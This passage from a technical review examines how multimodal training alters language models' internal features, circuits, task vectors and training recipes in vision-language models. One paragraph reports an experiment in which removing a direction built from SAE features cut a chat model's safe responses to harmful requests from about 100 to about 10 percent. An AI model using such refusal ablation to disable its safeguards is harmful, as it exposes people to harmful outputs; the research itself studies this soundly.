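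The comparison can't establish that, because the earlier checkpoint already has a vision encoder and a projector, so it is not the base language model. Google trained every part of the original PaliGemma on images before any task-specific training. If PaliGemma 2 followed that recipe, the language model in the earlier checkpoint had also learned from images, and the experiment would measure only what the last stage added. A feature such as the one for "ahead of", which mattered equally in both checkpoints, could have come from the text-only model or from the earlier image training.

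Even the difference between the two checkpoints has other possible explanations. The researchers took the ten directions from an SAE fitted to the later model, so if the earlier model represented "right side of" along a somewhat different direction, removing the later model's direction would miss part of it. The earlier model may also have been worse at VSR, which would leave its accuracy less room to fall. Fitting an SAE to each checkpoint and reporting both starting accuracies would help distinguish these explanations. To test for inheritance, the researchers could remove the directions from text-only Gemma 2 while it answers questions about written descriptions of scenes.

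### Shifts between two versions of a VLM

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, followed changes without SAEs. They started with a VLM already trained on images and compared it with a copy fine-tuned for a narrower purpose, such as emphasizing colors in captions. They grouped the original model's activations into clusters and treated the center of each cluster as a concept. For the examples in cluster k, with original activations aₘ and fine-tuned activations bₘ, the concept-shift vector is the average change:

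Δₖ = (1/n) Σₘ (bₘ − aₘ)

where n is the number of examples in the cluster. Khayatan and colleagues found that adding these vectors to the original concepts reproduced most of the concepts in the fine-tuned model. Other concepts appeared or disappeared altogether.

This sounds as if fine-tuning mostly moves whole concepts in straight lines, but the arithmetic allows a weaker reading. The center of the original cluster is the average of the aₘ. Adding the shift gives

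(1/n) Σₘ aₘ + (1/n) Σₘ (bₘ − aₘ) = (1/n) Σₘ bₘ

which is the average fine-tuned activation for the same examples. It will be close to a concept in the new model whenever those examples still form a cluster, even if each of them moved in a different direction. So the result mainly shows that fine-tuning preserved many of the old groupings.

Both models had already learned from images, so these shifts show how a VLM specializes, not how a text-only model becomes a VLM. The same calculation would work for the second question if researchers gave identical text to the text-only base model and the VLM's language backbone.

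### Drift on plain text

Most of these experiments use prompts with images, but in their work on LaVi, Yue and colleagues measured layer-wise distances on plain-text MMLU questions. All the VLMs they compared started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and were trained on the same data.

LaVi neither inserts visual tokens nor adds separate cross-attention layers to the language model. It uses the image to adjust layer normalization, the step that rescales each token's vector before attention and before the MLP. If t̂ is a normalized text vector, the usual step multiplies it by learned scales α and adds learned shifts β. LaVi adds image-dependent changes to both:

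(α + Δα) ⊙ t̂ + (β + Δβ)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. It does this in a quarter of the layers. The changes start at zero, so training begins with the original language model's behavior.

LaVi's hidden states stayed closest to the original model's. The table shows how much text ability each design kept. MBPP is a test of short programming problems, and the last column averages four image benchmarks.

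| Design | MMLU | MBPP | MATH | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.2 | 47.8 | – |
| Cross-attention | 64.8 | 62.4 | 40.8 | 64.5 |
| Token insertion | 66.2 | 63.6 | 42.4 | 65.9 |
| LaVi | 68.2 | 65.6 | 44.6 | 66.0 |

These VLMs were trained on the same data, so their differences come from how the image enters the language model and how that affects training. The cross-attention model lost the most text ability, even though its image vectors never pass through the language model's own attention and MLP weights, so a language model can lose text ability without processing visual tokens. Training on the short answers in the instruction data may explain some of the loss in all three designs. Tuning Qwen2 on the same questions and answers without the images would give a baseline for both the scores and the distances.

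A VLM and its text-only relative can also differ in their most extreme activations. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), the largest activation in Qwen2.5-VL 7B was 8,256, compared with 13,248 in text-only Qwen2.5 7B. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so images may not be the cause. Cosine distance would miss such a change if the vectors became shorter but kept their directions.

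LaVi also provides some evidence about depth. On image questions, the adjustments changed text tokens most in the early layers, and affected nouns and verbs more than conjunctions and punctuation. Yet the average image score was lowest, at 62.0, when Yue and colleagues put all the adjustments in the first quarter of the layers. It was 64.2 with the middle quarter, 63.4 with the last quarter and 66.0 with the adjustments spread evenly through the network.

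## Do circuits and tools found in the text-only model still work after multimodal training?

Circuits and tools from the base model are certain to carry over only when the language model is frozen and the prompt is plain text. Researchers have tested some of the other combinations of training and prompt type much more than others.

| | Frozen language model | Language model trained on images |
|---|---|---|
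| Text input | No change is possible | Task vectors compared in two VLMs, and little else |
| Image input | SAE tests, and one result on factual recall | SAE features, factual recall, circuits and steering |

Most of the evidence comes from trained VLMs processing images. If a tool from the text-only model fails in this setting, the cause could be changed weights, unfamiliar input or both. A success is more informative, because it shows that the tool still works despite both changes.

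### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested SAE transfer most thoroughly between base models and their chat versions, with no images involved. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of both versions and then swapped them. They replaced the model's activation at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and calculated

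loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the untouched model's next-token loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

At layer 16 of Mistral 7B's chat version, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. However, an SAE can score well on this measure and still make the language model seriously worse. For the Mistral chat model, L_clean was 1.70 and L_zero was 10.37, so an SAE that raised the loss to 2.00 would still score about 97 percent.

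Kissane and colleagues also found two kinds of failure. The swapped SAEs could not reconstruct unusually large activations, which occur on less than 1 percent of tokens, mostly at the marker that begins a text. The SAEs also did not transfer at all for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. Where transfer was imperfect, a little more training helped. Training on 5 million further tokens made Mistral's base SAE about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

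*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of new weights from the effect of new text, using SAEs trained on six base models. The fraction of variance the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5 percent when the input switched from web text to conversations, and by only another 2 to 3 percent when the chat model replaced the base model on the same conversations. Nobody has published the same breakdown for a VLM. The closest result is the slightly higher initial error that Naghashyar and colleagues reported in LLaVA-MORE's first few layers.

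The chat models also activated different features on some of the same text. On 13 to 17 percent of tokens, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Galichin and colleagues found that the lists of active features for those tokens overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5, although the SAE still described both sets of activations reasonably well.

Their refusal experiment shows why this matters to someone reusing an SAE. They used a base-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B and picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model's activations. Removing a direction built from these features cut the chat model's share of safe responses from about 100 percent to about 10 percent. When they picked 64 features from the base model's activations instead, the share fell only to about 70 percent. The two sets had five features in common. The base-model SAE was therefore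 still useful on the chat model, but choosing its features from the chat model's activations worked much better.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on VLMs in a LessWrong post, *Are SAE features from the base model still meaningful to LLaVA?* They applied an SAE from text-only Gemma 2B to the visual tokens that LLaVA-Gemma 2B produced for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, then trained a linear classifier to predict each photograph's category from the strengths of the SAE's 16,384 features.

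They scored the classifier by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight. The post lists 0.83 for LLaVA, without specifying the configuration, and 0.85 for the vision encoder alone. A classifier that used only the end-of-image marker scored 0.48. Of the three layers they tried for classification (6, 10 and 17), layer 10 worked best.

These scores are weak evidence that the features kept their meaning. A classifier can learn to associate any feature with dolphins, whatever it meant in text, and even an SAE with random weights would preserve a lot of information about the picture. The written descriptions of the features are better evidence because they came from text. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. At layer 0, the most common feature for the dolphin pictures was about cooking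 recipes and server deployment. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds, which suggests that the activations resembled those for the word "cloud" itself.

The VLM also differed more from the model the SAE was trained on than the post's title implies. Hinck, Olson and colleagues (2024) report in *LLaVA-Gemma* that they started with Gemma's chat version, then trained its weights on 665,000 instruction examples. Kissane and colleagues had found that SAEs fail to transfer between the base and chat versions of this model. Descriptions may stay recognizable even when reconstruction is poor, but Chen and colleagues can't confirm this because they measured classification, not reconstruction.

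The improvement with depth can occur without training the language model. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), text SAEs also fitted visual tokens better in later layers of the frozen Gemma 2. In a follow-up, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found that text-trained SAEs remained useful for classifying three sets of images with PaliGemma 2, though they call that result preliminary (*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, 2025).

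### Factual recall from pictures

Suppose someone asks a text-only model which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. Studies suggest that such a model produces the answer in two steps. First, MLPs in the early and middle layers add related facts, such as Argentina, to the residual stream at the positions of the glacier's name. Then attention in later layers carries the relevant fact to the last position, where the model answers.

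A photograph of the glacier doesn't include its name, so the VLM has to identify the glacier before it can look up the fact. Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the model identifies the glacier too late, the layers that hold the fact have already run.

Venhoff and colleagues also repeated their comparison of pictures and written names, this time asking the models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 questions per VLM, for part of their sample.

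| VLM | Text-only model, direct | VLM, direct | Text-only model, reasoning | VLM, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

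Two kinds of training largely avoid the drop in scores when a model gets a picture instead of a name. Gemma 3 was trained on images from the start, so its text-only scores come from giving the same model the name in writing. Qwen2.5-VL began as a text-only model but then had more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training. Its 7-billion-parameter version scores only 2 points lower with pictures, which could be chance. Model size alone is not enough, since Pixtral Large loses 12 points. Training on images from the start does not always close the gap either, as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each did 4 points worse with a picture than with a name.

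The benchmark compares LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 2's chat version rather than with Vicuna, so some of the 16-point gap may come from differences between those two text-only models. LLaVA-MORE's comparison does not have this problem, and its gap is 18 points.

Venhoff and colleagues looked for where recall happens by adding noise to either the written name or the visual tokens, then using attribution patching to estimate which attention and MLP layers the answer depended on. The text-only models used early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position. When the input was a picture, three LLaVA-type models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used both sites.

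They then tried to supply the missing step by copying the text-only model's early MLP outputs for the name into the VLM, using 100 questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. This recovered 35 percent of the gap on average, compared with 16 percent when they copied the outputs to random positions.

The later part of the recall circuit therefore seems to work well enough after image training to use facts supplied by the original model. The difference between 35 and 16 percent is harder to interpret because the method inserted outputs at the position that most favored the text-only model's answer, which was always right in this sample. The random version didn't have this advantage. Inserting outputs for a different glacier would show how many answers change just because the model was disturbed.

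Venhoff and colleagues also tried back-patching, which copies the activations of visual tokens from later layers into earlier ones. It recovered only 13 percent. However, this was not a fair test for every model. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, they copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, so the better-developed activations never reached the earliest MLPs.

One proposed explanation is that LLaVA-type models identify the object too late. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle layers onward in LLaVA, but from the beginning in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Because these classifiers used activations only at the question's token positions, they show when the object's identity reaches the question. The visual tokens may have carried it earlier.

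That possibility would fit the *LatentLens* results, in which visual tokens entering frozen models already resembled relevant words, but in the form those words take in the middle layers. An early MLP that responds to "Perito Moreno Glacier" in its early-layer form might then fail to respond to the same information in its middle-layer form, so the format would matter as much as the timing. Another possible cause is that visual tokens stop influencing the answer after the middle layers, leaving too few layers for the lookup, as suggested by Cohen and colleagues' work on LLaVA-1.5 7B, which Venhoff and colleagues cite.

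Reasoning before answering should help if the problem lies in the image input, because the model can write down the glacier's name and then process it as text. It closed the gap for both Pixtral models and more than half of the gap for LLaVA-1.5 13B. LLaVA-MORE and its text-only model both gained 5 points, so the gap between them stayed at 18 points. Either LLaVA-MORE did not use the reasoning prompt well, or image training had also damaged its recall from text. Testing LLaVA-MORE on the written name without a picture would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark does not include that condition for VLMs with a separate text-only model.

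### Two circuits for one task

The LLaVA results might be specific to factual recall. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks: counting objects, simple arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model might have to say how many bananas are in the list "car flower banana" or in an image of those objects. The study covered Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, whose language models were all updated during multimodal training.

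They divided each prompt into the data (the list or picture), the question and the last position, where the answer begins. They scored every attention head and every MLP neuron at each position with attribution patching, contrasting prompts that had different answers. For each task they kept the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. Text circuits contained 7 percent of the components on average, and image circuits contained 15 percent.

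Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so they adjusted the raw overlap, here called IoU:

normalized overlap = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

Two random circuits with 7 and 15 percent of the components would have an IoU of about 0.05. Correcting for this chance overlap would reduce a measured IoU of 0.16 to (0.16 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.12.

The normalized overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12 percent on average in the question and 38 percent at the last position. Averaged over all three, it was 18 percent. The overlap in the question was low even though the question's wording is the same in both versions. But the normalized overlap can't reach 100 percent when one circuit is larger than the other. If a circuit with 7 percent of the components lay entirely inside one with 15 percent, it would be only 44 percent. This limit probably matters less in the question,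 since Nikankin and colleagues attribute the extra size mainly to the large number of visual tokens.

Different components can still do the same job. When the text task was run with the question components from the image circuit, and the reverse, performance remained high, with the activity of all components outside the combined circuit replaced. Swapping the components at the last position also kept performance high, but swapping those at the data positions reduced it to the level of a random replacement.

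The image-specific part of the computation is therefore mostly in how the model processes the picture. Nikankin and colleagues compared two kinds of input using only circuits from the finished VLM, so their results do not show that training created the difference, or whether the VLM's text circuits match those of its base model.

They also measured how similar visual tokens were to the words of the matching text prompt. The similarity rose slowly with depth and reached higher values only after much of the information had already moved to the question tokens. Back-patching the visual tokens from later layers to earlier ones raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the accuracy gap between image and text.

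The reported gain comes from the best of many layer pairs tried, so some of it may be due to that search or to the additional processing. As a control, a similar procedure on the text versions gave smaller gains in about 79 percent of cases. The benefit for factual recall was limited, which agrees with the weak back-patching result in LLaVA.

### Task vectors and steering vectors

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) directly compares task vectors from a text-only model with those from its VLM. Task vectors are activations that summarize the task in a prompt. For example, five written pairs such as "Persimmon: orange" define the task of naming a food's color. The researchers recorded the activation at the separator between a question and its answer, then inserted it at the corresponding position when they gave the VLM a picture of a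 food with no instructions.

They did this for six tasks at the layer that worked best on separate validation examples. The vectors came from written examples in either the VLM or the text-only model it started from. The cosine column gives the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

| VLM | Text-only model | Accuracy, VLM's vector | Accuracy, text-only model's vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
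| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna | 32% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Idefics2 | Mistral | 51% | 52% | 0.89 |

The text-only model's vectors worked at least as well as the VLM's own. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14 percent, and putting the written examples in the prompt before the picture scored 18 percent in both VLMs. Vicuna's vectors may have done better than LLaVA's because instruction tuning made LLaVA less responsive to written examples, but a 5-point difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

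The cosines also need a baseline, because vectors for unrelated tasks had an average cosine of 0.58. With 0.58 rescaled to 0 and a perfect match kept at 1, LLaVA's 0.95 becomes 0.88 and Idefics2's 0.89 becomes 0.74. The tool changed somewhat but still worked. Both models had read the same text with no picture, so this is one of the few direct measurements of how image training affects a tool on text.

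Steering vectors for particular concepts give more mixed results. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave PaliGemma 2 10B a picture of a single yellow-orange color. They took the feature direction for red from a text SAE for Gemma 2 9B and added it to PaliGemma's visual tokens at layer 20. As they increased the steering strength, the VLM's most likely answer for the color changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

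They then tried to improve the VLMs' accuracy. For spatial relations, they computed a steering vector by contrasting words that express these relations with other words in the same sentences. They tried adding this vector at 16 layers and 6 strengths, chose the best combination on several hundred training questions, and tested it on 150 others from CV-Bench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| VLM | No change | Added to text tokens | Added to visual tokens | Added to both | Best written prompt |
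|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, amounts to 11 of the 150 questions, but the vector helped all three models. With the same layers and strengths, accuracy also rose by an average of 7.6 points on five other datasets. A good part of that average comes from Idefics3's score on CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple shapes, which a counting vector raised from 59.8 to 94.0. On the harder Super-CLEVR, it added only 2 points. Idefics3 started with a higher score on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, so something other than counting, perhaps the expected answer format, may have lowered its initial CLEVR score.

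It is also unclear how specific the vectors are. A vector for object attributes improved spatial accuracy as well. Gan and colleagues suggest that knowing the objects better helps the model locate them, but a general boost to the model's attention to detail would produce the same result. They mainly compare the vectors with written prompts, not with random vectors of equal size. They leave vectors taken from the VLM itself to future work.

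### Where a tool acts

There is strong evidence that image training preserves the mechanisms the language model uses for text. Task vectors from Vicuna and Mistral still work in VLMs after those models are trained on images. LLaVA's later layers can use facts computed by its text-only base model, and components that process the question in a text task can replace those that process it in an image task. Several VLMs also recover lost facts once they describe the image in words.

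There is equally good evidence that the models process images differently from text. Text and image circuits share few components, the components that process the data are not interchangeable, and LLaVA-type models do not use the early lookup site for images. Back-patching recovers at most a third of the gap, so a simple delay can't explain all of it.

These findings are compatible because they concern different positions in the prompt. The table lists tests in which the input was a picture.

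| Test | VLMs | Language model | Layers | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text SAE, *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* | Gemma 2 2B with CLIP | Frozen | All | Visual tokens | Good fit from about layer 18 |
| Text SAE, Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Gemma 2B | Trained | 0 to 17 | Visual tokens | Apt descriptions by layer 10 |
| Early fact lookup, Venhoff and colleagues | Three LLaVA-type models | Trained | Early | Visual tokens | Not active |
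| Circuit swap, Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | Trained | All | Visual tokens | No better than random |
| Circuit swap, Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | Trained | All | Question, last position | Performance stays high |
| Spatial vector, Gan and colleagues | PaliGemma 2, Idefics3 | Trained | 5–20 or 15–30 | Visual tokens | −0.7 to +3.3 points |
| Spatial vector, Gan and colleagues | PaliGemma 2, Idefics3 | Trained | 5–20 or 15–30 | Text tokens | +4.0 to +7.3 points |
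| Task vector, Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 | Trained | Best on validation set | Separator before the answer | As good as the VLM's own |

Tools from the text-only model mostly work on text tokens, even those that follow a picture, but they are unreliable on visual tokens, especially in early layers. Rajaram and colleagues also saw word vectors fail in LLaVA-NeXT, which fits this pattern. But the direction for red worked on visual tokens, and counting vectors helped slightly more there than on text, though by no more than three questions out of 150.

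Whether names and pictures appear to share circuits also depends on the level of detail examined. In Gemma 3 12B, Venhoff and colleagues found that recall used the same layers for both, while Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared components where the model processes the name or picture. Both findings can be true because a single MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the two inputs can use different ones. Gemma 3 was trained on images from the start, so adding images to a finished language model can't be the only cause of separate circuits.

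The least-studied case is a language model whose weights were updated during multimodal training and which is then given plain text. Among these experiments, only the cosine comparisons between task vectors test a tool or circuit from the base model on the same text before and after image training. There is also little evidence on how frozen language models process images. Some SAE results exist, but the only factual-recall results come from Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention instead of visual tokens. No study here compares circuits in a VLM with a frozen language model, which would show whether images and text use different circuits even when the language model's weights haven't changed.

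## How far do results from one training recipe carry over to another?

A controlled study changes one choice and holds the rest of the recipe fixed, so its result may not apply to a different recipe. The fixed parts differ greatly among four of the best-known studies, and the table gives each study's usual setup.

| Study | Language model | Connector | What training updates | Training data | Scoring |
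|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karamcheti and colleagues | Vicuna v1.5, 7B or 13B | Two-layer perceptron | Connector, language model | 665,000 instruction examples | Zero-shot on 12 benchmarks |
| McKinzie and colleagues | Apple's own, 1.2B | Small convolutional network | All weights | Up to about 400 billion tokens | Zero-, four- and eight-shot on 8 tests, before instruction tuning |
| Laurençon and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Pooling module or cross-attention | Connector, LoRA in the language model | 6,000 steps | Four-shot on 4 tests, before instruction tuning |
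| *VILA* | Llama 2 7B | Linear layer | Connector, language model | 25 million images, then instruction tuning | Zero- and four-shot on 4 tests, plus MMLU |

No two rows differ in only one respect. The closest match is between *VILA* and a model that Karamcheti and colleagues built on Llama 2 7B. Both use OpenAI's CLIP-L encoder, but they differ in image resolution, connector, data and scoring. TextVQA is the only test that counts toward the average score in all four studies.

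*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared two vision encoders under two training recipes and got different results. One encoder was the pretrained MetaCLIP, and the other was trained from scratch along with the rest of the model. The two did equally well when the language model also started from scratch. When the 1.7-billion-parameter language model had first been trained on a trillion text tokens, MetaCLIP fell behind, mostly on charts, visual detail and reading text in images. The paper's untested explanation is that a language model that already relies on text has trouble reshaping MetaCLIP's features, which lack fine detail.

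### Should builders train the vision encoder?

Karamcheti and colleagues found that training the vision encoder along with the rest of the model significantly lowered performance (p = 0.00381). The table shows some of their scores for 7-billion-parameter models, with and without an alignment stage. OCID-Ref tests whether a model can locate objects in clutter, and VizWiz includes unanswerable questions.

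| Test | One stage, encoder frozen | One stage, encoder trained | Two stages, encoder frozen | Two stages, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 64.1 | 42.6 | 60.5 | 19.2 |
| OCID-Ref | 44.6 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 16.4 |
| TextVQA | 44.5 | 38.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| VQAv2 | 77.1 | 73.5 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| VizWiz | 54.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 57.3 |

In the original localization results, both trained-encoder versions have the same label, so the first two rows here assume the order used for the other tests. With either order, most of the damage is in localization, and VizWiz scores rose. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been too small or too uniform, or that training on written answers doesn't lead an encoder to keep fine visual detail.

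Laurençon and colleagues write that their results contradict this finding, because adapting the pretrained parts of their model with LoRA raised its score. They suspect that LoRA is the key difference. But the two groups varied different things. Karamcheti and colleagues trained the language model in both versions and varied only the encoder. Laurençon and colleagues compared a version with both pretrained parts frozen against one with LoRA, and their two papers don't make clear whether they applied LoRA to the encoder. If they didn't, the whole gain came from adapting the language model and there is no contradiction.

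A better test of their explanation would train the language model with LoRA in both runs and the encoder with LoRA in only one. In another experiment that comes close to this, they used LoRA to adapt the encoder to images in their original shapes. The average score was 72.1, compared with 73.1 for square images, so light training of the encoder did not cause a collapse, although this experiment also changed the images.

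Image resolution may also affect whether freezing or training the image encoder works better. When McKinzie and colleagues instruction-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model, freezing the encoder was better by 2.2 points at low resolution, but training it was better by 2.9 points at 1,344 pixels. They think this is because pretraining had used only the lower resolution. Karamcheti and colleagues, who used 336-pixel images, also found freezing better, so the two studies agree where their conditions are most alike. An important remaining difference is that McKinzie and colleagues had already trained their encoder during multimodal pretraining.

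The effect of freezing the vision encoder also varies with the task. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned three VLMs into robot controllers and found that freezing the encoder lowered scores on the Simpler benchmark by 21 to 42 points. The paper suggests that the encoders had not learned to handle the kind of scenes a robot sees. Yet *MAPS* (2025) found that freezing the encoders generally improved a different robot model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence from earlier VLMs as mixed and reports large gains from training the encoder in a model that produces vectors for search. The Prismatic result is therefore good evidence about short training runs on LLaVA-1.5's data, but it should not be treated as a general rule.

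### Does a better language model make a better VLM?

Laurençon and colleagues replaced Llama 1 7B with Mistral 7B, and their average score rose from 62.5 to 67.6. Karamcheti and colleagues found no significant improvement when they replaced Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B.

Llama 1 was a much weaker starting point. It scored 35.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.1 percent for Mistral, while *VILA* gives 46.0 percent for Llama 2. Replacing Llama 1 with Mistral therefore raised the language model's MMLU score by 25 points, and replacing Llama 2 with Mistral raised it by about 14. The VLMs also differed in design. Laurençon and colleagues used cross-attention in this test, whereas Karamcheti and colleagues inserted visual tokens.

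The scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. Laurençon and colleagues averaged three question-answering accuracies with a CIDEr score for captions, which can exceed 100. A rise of about 20 points in CIDEr alone would raise the average by 5.1. They do not break the gain down by test, so it is unclear how much came from captions.

The result for Llama 2 was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01, but its p-value of 0.031 would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Large changes in both directions partly cancel out in the average.

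| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Localization, average of four | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 55.3 | 50.5 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 63.7 | 58.5 |

Mistral was better at locating objects and worse on diagrams and spatial relations. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that its strength in code and math may help it produce coordinates. Each set of results comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

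Two studies disagree about how much the type of connector matters, probably because one trained the language model and the other froze it. McKinzie and colleagues found that the connector made little difference, but they trained every weight, so their language model could adapt to whichever connector it had. Laurençon and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal, with average scores of 44.5 for a linear layer that compresses the image and 60.3 for their pooling module. The second score matches that of their frozen token-insertion model, so they appear to have run this comparison with the language model frozen and unable to adjust to a poor connector.

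### Equal scores from base and chat models

Karamcheti and colleagues also compared VLMs built on Llama 2 with VLMs built on Vicuna v1.5, its chat-trained descendant. Their overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.34854), but the Vicuna versions were wordier and more likely to describe things that were not in the picture. In one example, the Vicuna version wrongly described a man as holding a knife. When asked about the history of a place in a photograph, it described an old brick wall with a castle-like structure, while the Llama 2 version identified the Great Wall of China.

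The evidence for more hallucination is limited to a few printed examples. The two 7-billion-parameter versions scored nearly the same (86.6 and 86.7) on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. But POPE has only yes-or-no questions, so it would not detect an invented detail in a long description.

The two versions also had different prompts. Vicuna's included a standard instruction describing the assistant as giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and Llama 2's did not. Some of the wordiness may therefore come from the prompt. Giving both models the same instruction would show how much.

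The benchmark scores differ more than the average suggests. On VSR, which consists of true-or-false statements about object positions, the smaller Vicuna version scored 51.47 percent and the smaller Llama 2 version scored 63.67 percent. At 13 billion parameters the order reversed, with 70.05 percent for Vicuna and 65.71 percent for Llama 2. The score of 51.47 appears repeatedly in the results for Vicuna models with quite different encoders. Always giving the more common answer scores about 51 percent, so these models probably gave the same answer to every question. If so, the 12-point gap at the smaller size may reflect Vicuna's uniform answers more than any difference in spatial understanding.

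### Three generations of Llama

In *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026) built VLMs on Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same CLIP encoder and data. They first trained each model on captions for scientific figures, then on each of three tasks: school science questions (ScienceQA), yes-or-no questions about drawn scenes (VQA-Scene), and a task that uses maps of earthquakes.

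| Task | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 71.8 | – | 68.4 |
| VQA-Scene | 61.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Earthquake maps, text answers | 78.5 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| Earthquake maps, coordinates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 |

Newer models were not consistently better. Part of the jump in the last row comes from the answer format, because the two older models gave place names when asked for latitude and longitude. Llama 3.1 gave coordinates, but not very precise ones. The score falls steadily from 100 percent for an exact answer to zero at an error of 5,000 kilometers, so its 76.5 percent corresponds to an average error of about 1,200 kilometers.

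More surprisingly, the models got different questions right. On VQA-Scene, the correlation between question-by-question scores was 0.907 for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but −0.266 for Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 were therefore each more likely than average to get a question wrong when the other got it right.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the overlap. If every answer scores 0 or 1, p₁ and p₃ are the two accuracies and r is the correlation, then

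share both get right = p₁p₃ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₃(1 − p₃))

With p₁ = 0.618, p₃ = 0.656 and r = −0.266, both models would be right on 0.405 − 0.061, or about 34 percent, of the questions. Only Llama 3.1 would be right on 31 percent, only Llama 1 on 27 percent, and neither on 7 percent. Llama 3.1's accuracy is only 3.8 points higher, but on well over half the questions one model would be right and the other wrong.

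Horawalavithana and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 uses visual information differently, but a preference for "yes" or "no" could also produce the negative correlation in their results. If one model always answered "yes" and another always answered "no", exactly one of them would be right on every yes-or-no question with a single correct answer, without either using the image. In the 12 examples printed in the study, Llama 1 and Llama 2 each answer "yes" ten times, and Llama 3.1 answers "no" nine times. Scoring the questions whose correct answer is "yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "no" would show whether such a preference explains the correlation.

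The researchers also measured the attention outputs inside each model. In Llama 1, their average magnitude grew with depth to 82.2 at layer 31 of 32. It peaked at 46.5 in Llama 2 and was only 14.6 at layer 31 in Llama 3.1. The cosine similarity between consecutive layers' attention outputs fell to around zero or below in the deeper layers of the two older models, but was never negative in Llama 3.1. The researchers interpret this as a more stable process in which Llama 3.1 gradually refines its answer.

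Attention outputs are a weak basis for that conclusion, because each one is only an addition to the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0), one layer adds (0, 1, 0) and the next adds (0, 0, 1). The additions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the stream moves only from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.995. So the older models could also have refined their answers gradually. Measuring the residual stream itself would settle this.

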